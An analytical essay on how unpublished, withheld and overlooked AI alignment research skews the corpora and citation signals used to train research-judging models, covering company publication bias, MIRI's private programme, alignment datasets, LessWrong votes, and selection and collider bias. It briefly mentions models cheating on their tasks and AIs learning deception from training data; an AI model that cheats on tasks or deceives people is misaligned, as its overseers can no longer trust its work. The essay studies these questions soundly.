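In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke tried to measure the share of each company's research that goes to safety, using 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Anthropic's share appeared to be falling. One reader pointed out that the sample left out many posts on Anthropic's separate alignment blog. Another objected that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so most of the work that safety should be compared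 with is also missing. That objection seems decisive. If a company had 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects, it could publish 15 of the safety projects and five of the capabilities projects. Three-quarters of its public research would then be about safety, and outsiders would need its internal records to see that the true share was a fifth.

### Which results stay private

Whether a company withholds a larger share of its failures or of its successes matters more to a judge than how much it withholds overall. Suppose a company runs 100 projects and 40 succeed. If it withholds half of the failures and a quarter of the successes, the public sees 30 of each, an apparent success rate of 50%. If it withholds a quarter of the failures and half of the successes, the public sees 20 successes and 45 failures, a rate of 31%. The apparent rate matches the true 40% only if the company withholds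 the same share of both.

Leaving out null results makes research look too successful. Researchers also leave out small improvements, especially those that took a lot of engineering and involved no new idea. Without these, a judge would expect a typical success to be bigger than it is.

Lack of time biases the public record if it keeps some kinds of results unpublished more than others. People with little time write up their best results, as the teams at Anthropic seem to do, which has much the same effect as dropping null results. The bias could go the other way at a company that prioritizes using research over publishing it, because the people whose methods work may be too busy building them into products to write anything.

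Companies have more commercial reason to withhold successes than failures. A method that stops a model from cheating on its tasks makes for a better product, and a company may not want its competitors to have it. A method that doesn't work is worth much less, though knowing about it might save a competitor from trying the same thing. *On closed-door AI safety research* takes its clearest example of such withholding from the self-driving car industry, where people at the companies told interviewers in a 2025 study that they saw safety knowledge as a competitive edge rather than something to share for the public good. The evidence from AI companies is thinner and comes mostly from former employees.

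Dual-use research, which could do harm as well as good, is also more likely to stay private when it works. For example, an interpretability technique that might show how to make models more efficient is a risk only if it actually does. When a company keeps quiet about a successful attack on a safeguard, it hides both the researchers' success in finding the attack and the safeguard's failure. A judge trained on the research that was published would be too pessimistic about proposals to look for weaknesses and too optimistic about proposals to prevent them.

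When embarrassment leads a company to hold back a problem it can't solve, the record is distorted in the same two ways. Former DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the company had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse. It had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, so embarrassment can't have been the only motive. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* describes a similar complaint about OpenAI's economic research. At least two employees left amid frustration that the company had grown wary of publishing bad news about AI and jobs. Its chief strategy officer then wrote that OpenAI should "build solutions" as well as publish on hard subjects. That dispute wasn't about safety research, but it resembles what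 the former policy researcher said about problems without solutions.

*On closed-door AI safety research* also suggests that a company might discover a safety technique that works but costs too much to use, and keep it secret to avoid criticism for not using it. The paper offers no direct evidence of this.

Some research may stay private because of its subject rather than its outcome. If a model's training data is full of papers about AIs that deceive people, the model might learn that deceiving people is what AIs do. A company that withheld such papers for this reason would leave the corpus with less research on deception, but wouldn't necessarily make that research look more or less successful.

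Nobody can know the direction of the bias in advance, because it depends on why most of the missing research went unpublished. The public record makes research look too successful if the main reasons are null results and lack of time, and not successful enough if they are commercial value or dual use. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that mundane reasons such as time and small results probably explain most unpublished safety work, which would make the record too rosy. That is a reasonable guess, but the balance may differ between companies and could shift as commercial pressure grows. A collector can avoid guessing by calculating how far the success rate would move if every missing project had failed or every one had succeeded, but this requires knowing roughly how many are missing.

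### MIRI's research directions of 2017

MIRI, the nonprofit behind much early alignment theory, ran a large private research programme that left little public record. It began new research directions in 2017. In 2018 it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

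Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave several reasons for keeping research private. One was that a better understanding of how to align AI might also help people build more powerful AI, and it was very hard to tell in advance which insights would do so. Some might be like interval arithmetic, which tracks a computer's rounding errors but doesn't make it any faster, and MIRI would want to share those widely. Others might be like probability theory, which proved central to the invention of machine learning. Soares also reported that researchers thought more freely when they could tell a colleague an idea without first worrying that it might help people build more powerful AI, and he doubted that outsiders would get much from half-formed thoughts. He expected the secrecy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism.

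The policy applied before anyone knew how a project would turn out, so it didn't in itself favour successes or failures, but the exceptions to it could have. Soares's reasoning favoured releasing harmless successes and withholding those powerful enough to change how people build AI.

MIRI did describe the programme in outline. It was looking for new foundations for optimisation, easier to understand and align than gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which modern AI systems learn. It also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent, and to test some alignment problems in software. Its researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell. Soares said in 2018 that none of them expected the research to end soon.

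By December 2019 MIRI felt it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, MIRI (2020) announced that it was shifting its focus. In the same post Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. This was partly because progress was too slow given how soon they expected dangerous AI. Some of the staff still hoped to rescue the project.

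A judge could learn from this that an ambitious programme run by experienced researchers had failed, by its leaders' own account, after about three years. This is useful because many programmes end without anyone saying so. The post also gives some idea of the cost, since MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020 and these directions had been its largest focus for several years.

The judge couldn't learn what the researchers had tried or why it hadn't worked. Soares wasn't sure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the field or the underlying theory, and each explanation would call for a different lesson. If the execution was at fault, a similar proposal from another team might deserve a high score. If the field was too hard, the judge should mark down any attempt to replace gradient descent. If the theory was wrong, the judge should mark down proposals that share it, but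 it would need a description of the theory to do so. With so few details, the judge might instead learn to penalize something incidental, such as the use of Haskell.

A single label for the whole programme also obscures any successes within it. While working mainly on the new directions, Soares came across a solution to the original version of an older MIRI problem about tiling agents, which are AIs that build successors like themselves. There may have been other useful results, or many more failures, but the public record doesn't even include the number of experiments.

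MIRI warned that its public work from those years was unrepresentative of its research as a whole. The public work it found most interesting in 2020 was on Cartesian frames, a new way to describe an agent and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when every hypothesis under consideration may be false. A collector who took those as typical of MIRI's research would have missed its largest programme.

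## Public work that readers and collectors miss

Public work can enter a corpus only if someone finds it. Collectors search for certain words, follow certain people or copy certain websites. Each method is likely to find some kinds of work and almost certain to miss others, often without anyone deciding that the missed work matters less. Collectors then need to grade what they have found, and the easiest grades to obtain measure attention, such as a paper's citation count or the votes on a post.

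### The alignment research dataset

In 2022 Jan Kirchner and four colleagues released the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, an early attempt to gather the field's papers and posts in one place. For papers, they started from a bibliography that others had compiled in early 2020, then added articles that they found in other reading lists or chose themselves. They were strict in order to include as few irrelevant papers as possible.

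In one count of alignment research papers by year, the number on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal, appeared to fall after 2020, even as posts multiplied on the Alignment Forum, a specialist site for the field. The apparent fall came from the reading lists used to gather the papers. Most of the lists dated from 2020 or earlier, and nobody had updated them.

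To find what they had missed, they trained a classifier on titles and abstracts to tell alignment papers from papers that alignment papers merely cite. They ran it on every paper in arXiv's artificial-intelligence category and added those that scored above 75%. With these papers included, the fall became a steep rise. The new papers also filled part of the gap between theoretical work on the foundations of alignment and more applied work on agents. A judge trained on the first version would have learned from a collection that made the field appear to be shrinking and more divided than it was.

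A classifier trained on an existing collection can fill only some of its gaps, because it learns what an alignment paper looks like from the papers already there. It will find overlooked papers that resemble those, but it will probably give low scores to papers with unfamiliar vocabulary, and that vocabulary may be why the reading lists left them out.

StampyAI, a volunteer group, maintains the successor to this collection, the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, whose public copy has 14,271 entries. Software copies 17 blogs and organisations' websites in full, including those of MIRI and OpenAI, so even their minor posts are included. The dataset takes only "selected posts" from LessWrong and the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Documents from elsewhere are added one at a time, after somebody notices them. The maintainers also warn that the LessWrong posts overemphasise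 doom and existential risk.

File formats can also remove work from a collection. An early version of one dataset labeled the papers that people had checked by hand "pos" and the classifier's other finds "unlabeled", and it included full text only for the "pos" papers. Daniel O'Connell then added a loading script that skips any entry without text, so anyone who used it would have lost the unlabeled papers without warning.

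The script also leaves out comments, because nested replies don't fit neatly into a table. The dataset has a column for the number of comments on each post, so a judge could learn that a post drew 80 comments but not that one of them refuted it.

### Following references

A former quantitative trader who was new to AI safety built a more recent collection by following citations, as described in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*. The collector started with about 350 papers from Claude and some existing lists, then gathered the roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them. Claude then read the 3,000 or so that it had confidently classed as AI safety.

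The rule favours recent work because a paper can cite only what already exists. A paper from 2020 could cite far fewer of the 350 than a paper from 2025, and the collector suspects that 2020 and 2021 are especially poorly covered. The rule also misses work by people who reached the same problems without knowing the field's literature. Blog posts are scarce because the collector couldn't find a systematic way to gather them. This probably leaves out more theory than engineering, since Kirchner and colleagues found that most work on the foundations of alignment appeared on the Alignment Forum.

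A reader noticed that the collection also had nothing from Distill, an online journal known for its interpretability research, and lacked two papers from Transformer Circuits, the site where Anthropic publishes much of its own interpretability research. The reader, who used to work on the Transformer Circuits team, added that the arXiv copies of those papers have almost no citations, presumably because people cite the originals. A judge that took citation counts from arXiv copies could mistake well-known papers for ignored ones.

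### How the 2025 Shallow Review chose its links

Arb Research searched more widely for its 2025 survey of the field. According to the project's *Methodology*, the reviewers collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and every paper by about 120 AI safety researchers. They also collected all Alignment Forum posts, all LessWrong posts about AI and four people's regular lists of links, and searched Twitter and conference pages less systematically. They used only public sources.

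Somewhere between a fifth and a third of the links got into the review, depending on which starting total is used, because the totals count different things. The project's published data has 3,300 candidate links. The reviewers say the raw scrape had more than 2,000 links to papers, organisations and posts, and that about 700 of these made it into the review. The finished review has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024. The hundred or so beyond the 700 are presumably among those that the reviewers added by hand.

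A search for "alignment" also turns up papers on matching sequences, which have nothing to do with AI safety, so that share isn't low in itself. It matters more which relevant papers were lost. A language model filtered the links before people went through them, and the reviewers found that this automated pass had systematic omissions. They set the filter to be cautious about discarding anything and then checked its output by hand, but that check couldn't recover papers the filter had already discarded.

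The list of researchers also skews the corpus toward the people on it. Suppose that tracked researchers and everyone else each write 100 relevant papers of equal quality, and 40% of each group's papers use one of the search phrases. The author list and the keywords would together find all 100 papers by tracked researchers but only 40 by the others. Tracked researchers would have written 71% of the papers in the corpus, although they wrote only half of the relevant papers.

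The reviewers admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that somebody can already write a paper about. Their counts fit this. They list 57 outputs from miscellaneous attempts to attack current models and 44 on sparse coding, the agenda that includes sparse autoencoders. They list only ten on agent foundations, the study of what agency and goals are, and four on asymptotic guarantees, or proofs that a safety process would succeed given enough resources. Some of this difference must reflect how many people work on each agenda. But an attack on a model can become a paper within weeks, while a half-formed idea about agency may spend years in private documents and chat servers, which the review mostly leaves out.

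The reviewers also caution that being left out of the review isn't strong evidence against a paper or a researcher. A collector who assumed that everything in the review was good work and everything else was bad would be ignoring this advice.

A corpus can have the opposite fault and include work that doesn't exist. A commenter from AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected approaches to alignment, reported that the review's entry on the company's work had three correct links with invented titles. The entry also cited an apparently nonexistent critique, with a web address that still contained placeholder text. The commenter suspected that a language model had produced the errors. A judge could have wrongly concluded from the entry that an agenda had drawn an objection.

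### Votes and the LessWrong annual review

LessWrong readers can vote posts up or down, and votes from established members count for more. Each year, members also nominate posts from an earlier year, review them and vote again, and the site puts 50 in a "best of" collection. This is more careful than counting votes in the week a post appears, and a collector could easily use the 50 as examples of success.

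The figures come from *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, and cover posts on every subject, not just alignment.

| Stage | Posts from 2023 | Posts from 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Written | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 662 | 671 |
| At least one review and a positive vote total | 209 | 196 |
| Selected | 50 | 50 |

About 1% of posts reach the end, and most of the others are never nominated. For 2024, 4,155 posts (86%) received no nomination. Some were surely weak, and members knew it, but many others were probably forgotten or never had many readers.

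The number of posts fell by 23% between the two years, but the number of nominations hardly changed, so a post's chance of being nominated rose from 10.6% to 13.9%. The posts may have improved, but a simpler explanation is that members only have time to reconsider about 670 posts a year, however many are written. The last stage does work this way, because the collection has 50 places every year. Two years of data can't settle the question, but if the simpler explanation is right, a label from this process partly reflects how much competition a post had.

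The collection is also concentrated by author. Joe Carlsmith took first place in the 2024 review and wrote six of the top 50 posts. His posts may well have deserved their places, but a well-known writer's posts are also more likely to have been read. About a hundred people wrote reviews in each of the two years, so a good post by an unknown writer needs one of them to come across it.

Early votes can also lead to more votes. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single positive vote as soon as they appeared. Those comments' final ratings were about 25% higher on average than those of comments without the added vote. The experiment wasn't on an alignment forum, but LessWrong also shows readers a post's score and gives more prominence to recent posts with high scores, so some of the difference between two posts'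 scores is likely to be luck.

### Papers recognised late

Citations accumulate over years, so they can make up for a paper's slow start, but this sometimes takes decades. In 2004 Anthony van Raan, who studies how scientists cite each other, gave the name "sleeping beauties" to papers that go almost unnoticed for a long time and then suddenly attract a lot of attention.

Qing Ke and three colleagues proposed a way to measure this in 2015. Write c₀ for a paper's citations in the year it appears, cₜ for its citations t years later, and m for the year in which they peak. Draw a straight line from the first year's count to the peak. The paper's "beauty coefficient" adds up how far it falls below that line each year:

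B = Σ [c₀ + (cₘ − c₀)·t/m − cₜ] / max(1, cₜ), summed from t = 0 to m.

A paper whose yearly citations grow steadily from 0 to 30 over ten years follows the line and has B = 0. If a paper gets no citations in years 0 through 9 and 30 in year ten, the line rises by 3 citations each year, so B = 3 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) = 135. The two papers have the same peak, but a collector who graded them after five years would call the second a failure.

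Ke and colleagues applied the measure to about 22 million papers and found no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Their most extreme cases include Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what statisticians now call principal component analysis, a method that became far more useful once computers could do the arithmetic. They also include the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued that quantum mechanics was incomplete. Physicists debated that paper from the start, so even a paper with few citations may have had many attentive readers.

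These findings are about science in general. Alignment research is so young that a paper that takes 30 years to be noticed would almost certainly still be overlooked today. There is also an obvious reason to expect such papers in this field, because some of its work concerns AI systems that didn't exist when it was written.

### Scientific Judge

Developers have nevertheless trained judges on citation counts. The largest effort is Scientific Judge, a model described in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026). It reads the titles and abstracts of two papers and predicts which has more citations. Tong, Li and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on 720,341 pairs, rewarding correct predictions. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, because citation rates differ between fields and older papers have had longer to gather citations. About 83% of the pairs are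 in physics and 10% in computer science.

Their case for citations starts from David Hume, who argued that a standard of taste can come from the joint verdict of qualified judges, even though individual preferences differ. Researchers give a verdict of this kind when they use and extend each other's work over many years, and citations record it. Citations are also plentiful, whereas paying experts to compare papers is expensive and yields only those experts' opinions. I(p), the impact of a paper p, is the total number of citations that it can be expected to receive over all time:

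I(p) = lim (N → ∞) Σ E[cₜ(p)], summed from t = 1 to N.

The argument for judging papers by their citations has some merit. A paper that hundreds of researchers have built on has passed a sort of test, and no panel of experts could grade two million papers. But Hume expected critics to have read the poem they were judging, and researchers may never have read a paper that has no citations.

The definition counts citations with no time limit, so it would also give a sleeping beauty full credit, but the labels can include only the citations received so far. To test the judge on new work, Tong and colleagues used papers from 2025 and citation counts from July 2026, so the papers had had between seven and 19 months to be noticed. The team acknowledges that some papers with high potential get few citations at first.

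Training improved Scientific Judge at its intended task. On the main test, the larger of the two principal versions improved from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 Thinking at 81.6%. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. On papers from 2025, it scored 83.1%.

The team also tested the judge on 541 pairs in which the same computer scientist was linked to both papers, and on another 245 in which the two papers were on closely similar topics. Training still improved both main versions by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the judge isn't just recognising famous laboratories. Its taste also extends beyond citations, since it agreed with reviewers at ICLR, the machine-learning conference, on 88.5% of pairs. These pairs were easy, though, because the team had removed the papers on which reviewers disagreed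 most or were least confident, and then kept only those with the highest and lowest ratings. The median gap in ratings was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale.

The main weakness for judging overlooked work comes from how the team formed its pairs. To avoid training on differences that might be chance, they kept a pair only if the more-cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total. Two papers with fewer than eight citations are therefore never paired, and a paper with fewer than eight can appear in the training data only as the one not preferred, however good it is. The main test is stricter, requiring a lead of at least 32 citations.

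The team began with 2.9 million papers and found citation counts for 2.3 million, so about a fifth were lost even earlier. If less prominent papers were more likely to lack a count, this step would add some visibility bias.

High accuracy therefore shows that Scientific Judge can predict which papers other researchers will notice and use, but not that it would recognise a good paper they had overlooked, because the test counts choosing such a paper as a wrong answer. The team also used a smaller version of the judge to train a second model to propose research ideas, so any failure to recognise such work could also affect which ideas that model proposes.

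### HindSight

An idea that nobody has carried out has no citations. Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, gets round this by borrowing citations from later papers. A model proposes an idea using only literature from before a cutoff date, in this case June 2023. A program then compares the idea with 27,589 AI papers from the following 30 months. Each paper has an impact score

h = 0.6 × ĉ + 0.4 × v,

where ĉ is its citation count rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and v is 1 if it appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. The idea gets the score of the highest-scoring paper that closely resembles it, or 0 if none does.

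Jiang used HindSight to score 200 ideas, half from a model that could look up earlier papers and half from the same model without that access. The first group averaged 0.297 and the second 0.119. A language model rated the two groups almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Within the first group, ideas that the language model considered more novel tended to get lower HindSight scores (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel.

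The correlation can't establish that, though it may be true. An idea scores well if it resembles work that researchers later published, so an original idea that nobody pursued scores 0, and so does nonsense. Of the 200 ideas, 77 matched nothing. Jiang accepts that a zero doesn't make an idea bad and that the method may undervalue revolutionary work.

One of the ideas was to use game theory to align groups of AI systems. The language model gave it 8 out of 10, and Jiang considers it too broad to publish. That may be right, but Arb Research lists 12 outputs from late 2024 to late 2025 under an agenda that uses game theory to predict how AI systems will behave together. A vague idea can be related to real research without resembling any one paper closely enough to count as a match.

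The size of the result also depends heavily on the threshold for a match. Similarities between AI texts were nearly all between 0.91 and 0.98, and Jiang required 0.96. At 0.93, almost every idea matches something and the two systems score nearly the same. At 0.965, the system with access to papers scores 3.8 times as high as the other. It leads throughout that range, so the direction of the result seems solid.

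The scores probably reflect conferences more than citations. The median idea from the system with access to papers scored 0.403. A match at a leading conference is worth 0.4, which leaves only 0.003 for citations. This would be expected if a few papers have very high citation counts, because rescaling the counts against the most-cited paper pushes nearly all the others close to zero.

A more serious problem is that the model's training data ran to December 2023, six months past the cutoff. The data may therefore have included some of the papers that the model was credited with anticipating, so those six months are not the safety margin that Jiang treats them as. One of the best matches, an idea for controlling image generators, resembled IP-Adapter, a paper with 1,397 citations that came out in August 2023, after the cutoff. Both systems used the same model, so this doesn't by itself explain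 the gap between them, but it weakens the claim that either one anticipated later work.

With an earlier training cutoff, HindSight would be a reasonable test of whether a system can predict where a field is going. It would still provide little evidence about whether the field was right to go there, or about the ideas the field passed over.

### Learning from unlabelled work

A judge can treat overlooked work as unrated rather than bad. Positive-unlabelled learning trains on some examples known to be positive and a larger group that may be positive or negative. StampyAI's early dataset used labels of this kind, marking papers that nobody had checked as "unlabeled" rather than "negative". Those labels recorded whether a paper was about alignment, but the same approach works for judging whether a post is good.

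Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed in 2008 how to correct for the missing labels in a simple case. Let x be the features of a post that the judge can see, and c the probability that a good post gets a label saying so. If c is the same for all good posts, and bad posts never get the label, then

P(labelled | x) = c × P(good | x).

Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are good, and readers notice and praise 50 of those. Then c, the share of good posts that readers praise, is 0.25. A judge trained with the other 950 posts labeled bad will estimate that 5% of posts are good. Dividing by c gives the correct 20%. Dividing every probability by the same number doesn't change the judge's ranking of the posts.

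The share of good posts that readers notice, c, probably differs between authors. Suppose well-known authors and newcomers each write 500 of the posts, including 100 good ones, and readers notice 40 of the good posts by well-known authors but only 10 by newcomers. Then 8% of the posts by well-known authors have a label, compared with 2% of those by newcomers. Dividing both by the overall c of 0.25 gives 32% and 8%, although the true figure is 20% for each group, so the judge still ranks well-known authors too high. Using a separate c for each group, 0.4 and 0.1, would give 20% for both. Estimating those two values would require reading a random sample of the unlabelled posts from each group and counting the good ones.

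Some posts without praise have been considered fairly, and treating them as unknown would be wasteful, but they can be hard to tell from posts that were overlooked. In the LessWrong review, for example, 475 of the 671 nominated posts from 2024 didn't get both a review and a positive vote total. The published totals don't separate posts that nobody reviewed from posts that voters disliked, though only the second group received anything like a negative grade.

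Ordinary votes can sometimes show whether a low-scoring post had few readers or a mixed reception, because StampyAI's dataset records both a post's score and its number of votes. A post with a score of 5 from two votes has probably had few readers, and a collector should leave it unlabelled. A score of 5 from 40 votes suggests that many people read the post and disagreed about it.

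## How missing work changes what a judge learns

Missing work misleads a judge if three things are true:

1. A project's outcome affects its chance of entering the corpus.
2. The judge learns from the corpus how often projects succeed.
3. People use the judge on projects that haven't been through the same filter.

The judge's probabilities will then be wrong, even if every label in the corpus is right. But each of these premises can fail.

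Outcomes affect which alignment research becomes public, since researchers drop null results and companies hold back valuable methods. The resulting biases could cancel out, but only by luck.

A judge that gives probabilities usually learns the corpus's success rate. If half the projects of some kind in the corpus succeeded, answering 50% gives the lowest average penalty in training. A judge built from a language model is also influenced by the large amount of text the model was already trained on, but that text has gaps too. Chauhan (2026) argues in *Dead Science Walking* that AI systems that do science learn to overestimate how often hypotheses succeed, because the literature has too few null results.

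Chauhan measures this with a "null result gap", the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true. For psychology these are roughly 92% and 36%, a gap of 56 points. The gap is a useful warning, but it mostly measures how often the literature presents false hypotheses as successful. If a literature had no false findings but left out every failure, its gap would be zero, and a judge trained on it would still learn that everything works.

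A judge that ranks papers already accepted by a conference can safely learn from the conference's past papers, because both sets went through much the same filter. The same corpus would mislead a judge that screens untried ideas, because those ideas haven't been filtered. Screening untried ideas is the intended use in both *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*.

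### The selection ratio

The size of the error is easiest to calculate using odds, which are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. For example, a success rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4.

Let p be the share of projects in the target population that succeed, s₁ the inclusion probability of a successful project and s₀ that of an unsuccessful one. Out of N projects, the corpus will contain on average N·p·s₁ successes and N·(1 − p)·s₀ failures. Dividing one by the other gives

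odds in the corpus = p/(1 − p) × s₁/s₀.

The last term, s₁/s₀, is the selection ratio. The odds of success in the corpus are the true odds multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose that 20 of 100 projects succeed, and the corpus includes 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures. The corpus then holds 16 successes and 16 failures, so a true success rate of 20% looks like 50%. In terms of odds, the selection ratio of 4 (80% divided by 20%) turns true odds of 1 to 4 into even odds.

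The apparent success rate is distorted when successes are more likely than failures to be included, however much work is missing in total. If 20% of projects succeed, but a corpus includes 8% of the successes and 2% of the failures, the apparent success rate will be 50%. Gathering ten times as many projects in the same way would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 50%.

Small biases also compound quickly, even if no single step looks especially unfair. If success makes a project 1.4 times as likely to get through each of the four steps from project to training example, successful projects are nearly 4 times (1.4⁴) as likely as unsuccessful ones to become training examples.

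| True success rate | Rate in the corpus if the selection ratio is 4 | Rate in the corpus if it is 1/4 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 17% | 1% |
| 20% | 50% | 6% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 80% | 94% | 50% |

The formula also works for any one kind of project, using that kind's own success rate and selection ratio. Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, derive it in logarithms, where selection adds the log of the ratio to the log of the true odds. They were interested in deliberate selection. When one outcome is very rare, developers often discard many of the common cases, or duplicate the rare ones, before they train a model.

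This practice offers some evidence that trained models pick up the distortion. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested models that combine many decision trees and found that their probabilities became steadily less reliable the more developers oversampled the rare outcome. None of these models judged research. Their developers also had an advantage over a collector of alignment research, because they chose the selection ratio and could try to undo its effect.

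### Deciding whether to fund a project

Suppose a project takes six months of a researcher's time, and success would be worth 15 months. The project is worth funding if its chance of success is above 6/15, or 40%. A judge that learned a 50% success rate from the corpus would recommend it, because the expected return would be 7.5 months. If the true rate is 20%, the expected return is only three months, half the time the project takes.

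Suppose a company succeeds in 50 of 100 projects, but publishes only 20% of its successes and 80% of its failures. Outsiders see 10 successes and 40 failures. A judge that learned from these would estimate a 20% chance of success and reject similar projects, even though they would return an average of 7.5 months for every six spent.

The error does no harm if the decision would have been the same anyway. If success were worth 50 months, the project would be worth funding at any chance above 12%, so it wouldn't matter whether the judge said 20% or 50%. In alignment research, the threshold may be higher than it looks, because a project has to be weighed against what the researcher would otherwise have done. That is usually another alignment project, which might also help prevent a catastrophe. So the great value of preventing a catastrophe doesn't by itself make the error harmless for most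 alignment projects.

### Judges that only compare proposals

Many judges only pick the better of two proposals and never output a probability, so their developers could reasonably object that these judges don't need a base rate. A laboratory that will certainly run ten projects, and only needs to know which ten, doesn't need one either.

The objection holds if inclusion depends on the outcome alone. Suppose projects with a certain feature succeed 20% of the time and projects without it 10%. With a selection ratio of 4, the success rates in the corpus are 50% and 31%. Both are far too high, but projects with the feature still correctly rank higher. The odds ratio, which is the odds of success with the feature divided by the odds without it, is 2.25 both in the corpus and in reality.

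Epidemiologists have long relied on this in case-control studies. They recruit most of the people who have a disease and a small fraction of those who don't, then compare how many in each group were exposed to a possible cause. The proportion of sick people in the study doesn't show how common the disease is, but the odds ratio can still be right, provided that exposure doesn't affect which healthy people get into the study.

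Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, set out the general rule. Applied to research, it is

odds ratio in the corpus = true odds ratio × k₁/k₀,

where k₁ is the selection ratio for projects with the feature and k₀ is the ratio for projects without it. If the two are equal, the comparison survives.

Some visibility bias is therefore harmless to a judge that only compares. If fame doubles a project's chance of entering the corpus whether or not the work is sound, famous and unknown authors have the same selection ratio, and the judge can still compare them correctly. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, proved similar results for outcomes that are counts, which could include citations, but also showed that selection generally distorts the plain ratio of two probabilities. In the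 example above, the feature doubles the success rate in reality but multiplies it by only 1.6 in the corpus.

A judge that is too simple for its subject can still go wrong when inclusion depends only on outcomes. Fithian and Hastie invented an example about oatmeal and a rare disease. One person in ten has a family history of the disease, and for them oatmeal raises the risk from 2% to 37%. For everyone else it lowers the risk from 0.7% to 0.005%. They fitted a model in which oatmeal had the same effect on everyone's odds. In the whole population, oatmeal appeared to multiply the odds of disease by about 4, because nearly all the cases were in people with a family history. In a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, it appeared to cut the odds by more than half.

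The conclusion reversed because sampling more of the sick made the disease look common even among people without a family history, so the model gave them much more weight. A language model is less likely to make this mistake because it can learn that a feature helps in one kind of research and hurts in another. But it needs enough examples of both kinds, and there aren't many in alignment research.

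Pairs of ideas can also have a skewed base rate. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* took both ideas in each pair from the same conference paper, and a typical paper compares a new method with older ones. If the new method loses, the comparison often goes unpublished. Suppose new methods win half of all comparisons, published or not, and a win makes publication nine times as likely. A judge that always picked the new method would then be right in 90% of the published comparisons.

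Evidence on whether judges learn to favour new ideas too much is mixed. The same team tested its judge on 33 pairs, each setting an unpublished idea against an older method. The judge got 21 right (63.6%), compared with 77% on published pairs. A judge that favoured new ideas too much might well show such a fall, but with only 33 pairs the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 47% to 78%. On the published pairs, the judge did about equally well whether the newer idea had won or lost, which is decent evidence against a strong preference for novelty.

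*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* reports that nearly all of its trained models were biased towards the newer idea on the easiest pairs. One model sometimes justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent", although neither description gave a date. The team suspects that this subset was unbalanced and argues that recent ideas are often stronger. Recent ideas probably are often stronger, but people also have little reason to enter a new method on a public leaderboard if it does badly, so leaderboards would make new ideas look better than they are.

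### Famous and unknown authors

Comparisons fail more badly when a feature and the outcome together determine what enters the corpus. Suppose famous authors and unknown authors each produce 200 projects, and half of each group is sound, so fame is unrelated to quality. Readers look at everything by famous authors and eventually find the sound work by unknown authors, but the unsound work by unknown authors disappears.

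| Group | Projects | In the corpus |
|---|---:|---:|
| Famous author, sound | 100 | 100 |
| Famous author, unsound | 100 | 100 |
| Unknown author, sound | 100 | 100 |
| Unknown author, unsound | 100 | 0 |

In this corpus, unknown authors are always right and famous authors are right half the time. A judge choosing between two equally good proposals would pick the one by the unknown author, even if it never gave a probability. Its developers would find that this rule worked very well on held-out projects from the same corpus.

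The example is extreme, but the effect doesn't require perfect censorship. Suppose the corpus includes 80% of the famous authors' work, 40% of the unknown authors' sound work and 10% of their unsound work. In the corpus, unknown authors are then right 80% of the time, while famous authors are still right only half the time.

Statisticians call this collider bias, because two causes, here fame and soundness, "collide" in a common effect, inclusion in the corpus. It is also called Berkson's paradox. *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) gave examples of two diseases that were unrelated in the general population but associated among hospital patients, since each disease affects who ends up in hospital. Studies of COVID-19 that included only people who had been tested or admitted to hospital had the same problem. *Collider bias undermines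 our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* warns that such samples can create an association, hide one or reverse it.

Jiang and Ding worked out the direction of the error in some common cases. If soundness and fame both help a project get into the corpus, and neither makes the other more effective, fame will look like a less favorable sign of soundness than it is. Anything else that gets weak work noticed, such as a fashionable topic or a large computing budget, will also tend to look like a mark of weak work.

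The error can also go the other way. Famous researchers may be free to leave their failures unpublished, while students publish everything because they need a thesis. Suppose both succeed half the time, students publish all their projects, and famous researchers publish 80% of their successes and 20% of their failures. The famous researchers will appear to succeed 80% of the time. Nobody has measured which pattern is more common in alignment research, so it would be a mistake to guess at a correction to a judge for fame in either direction.

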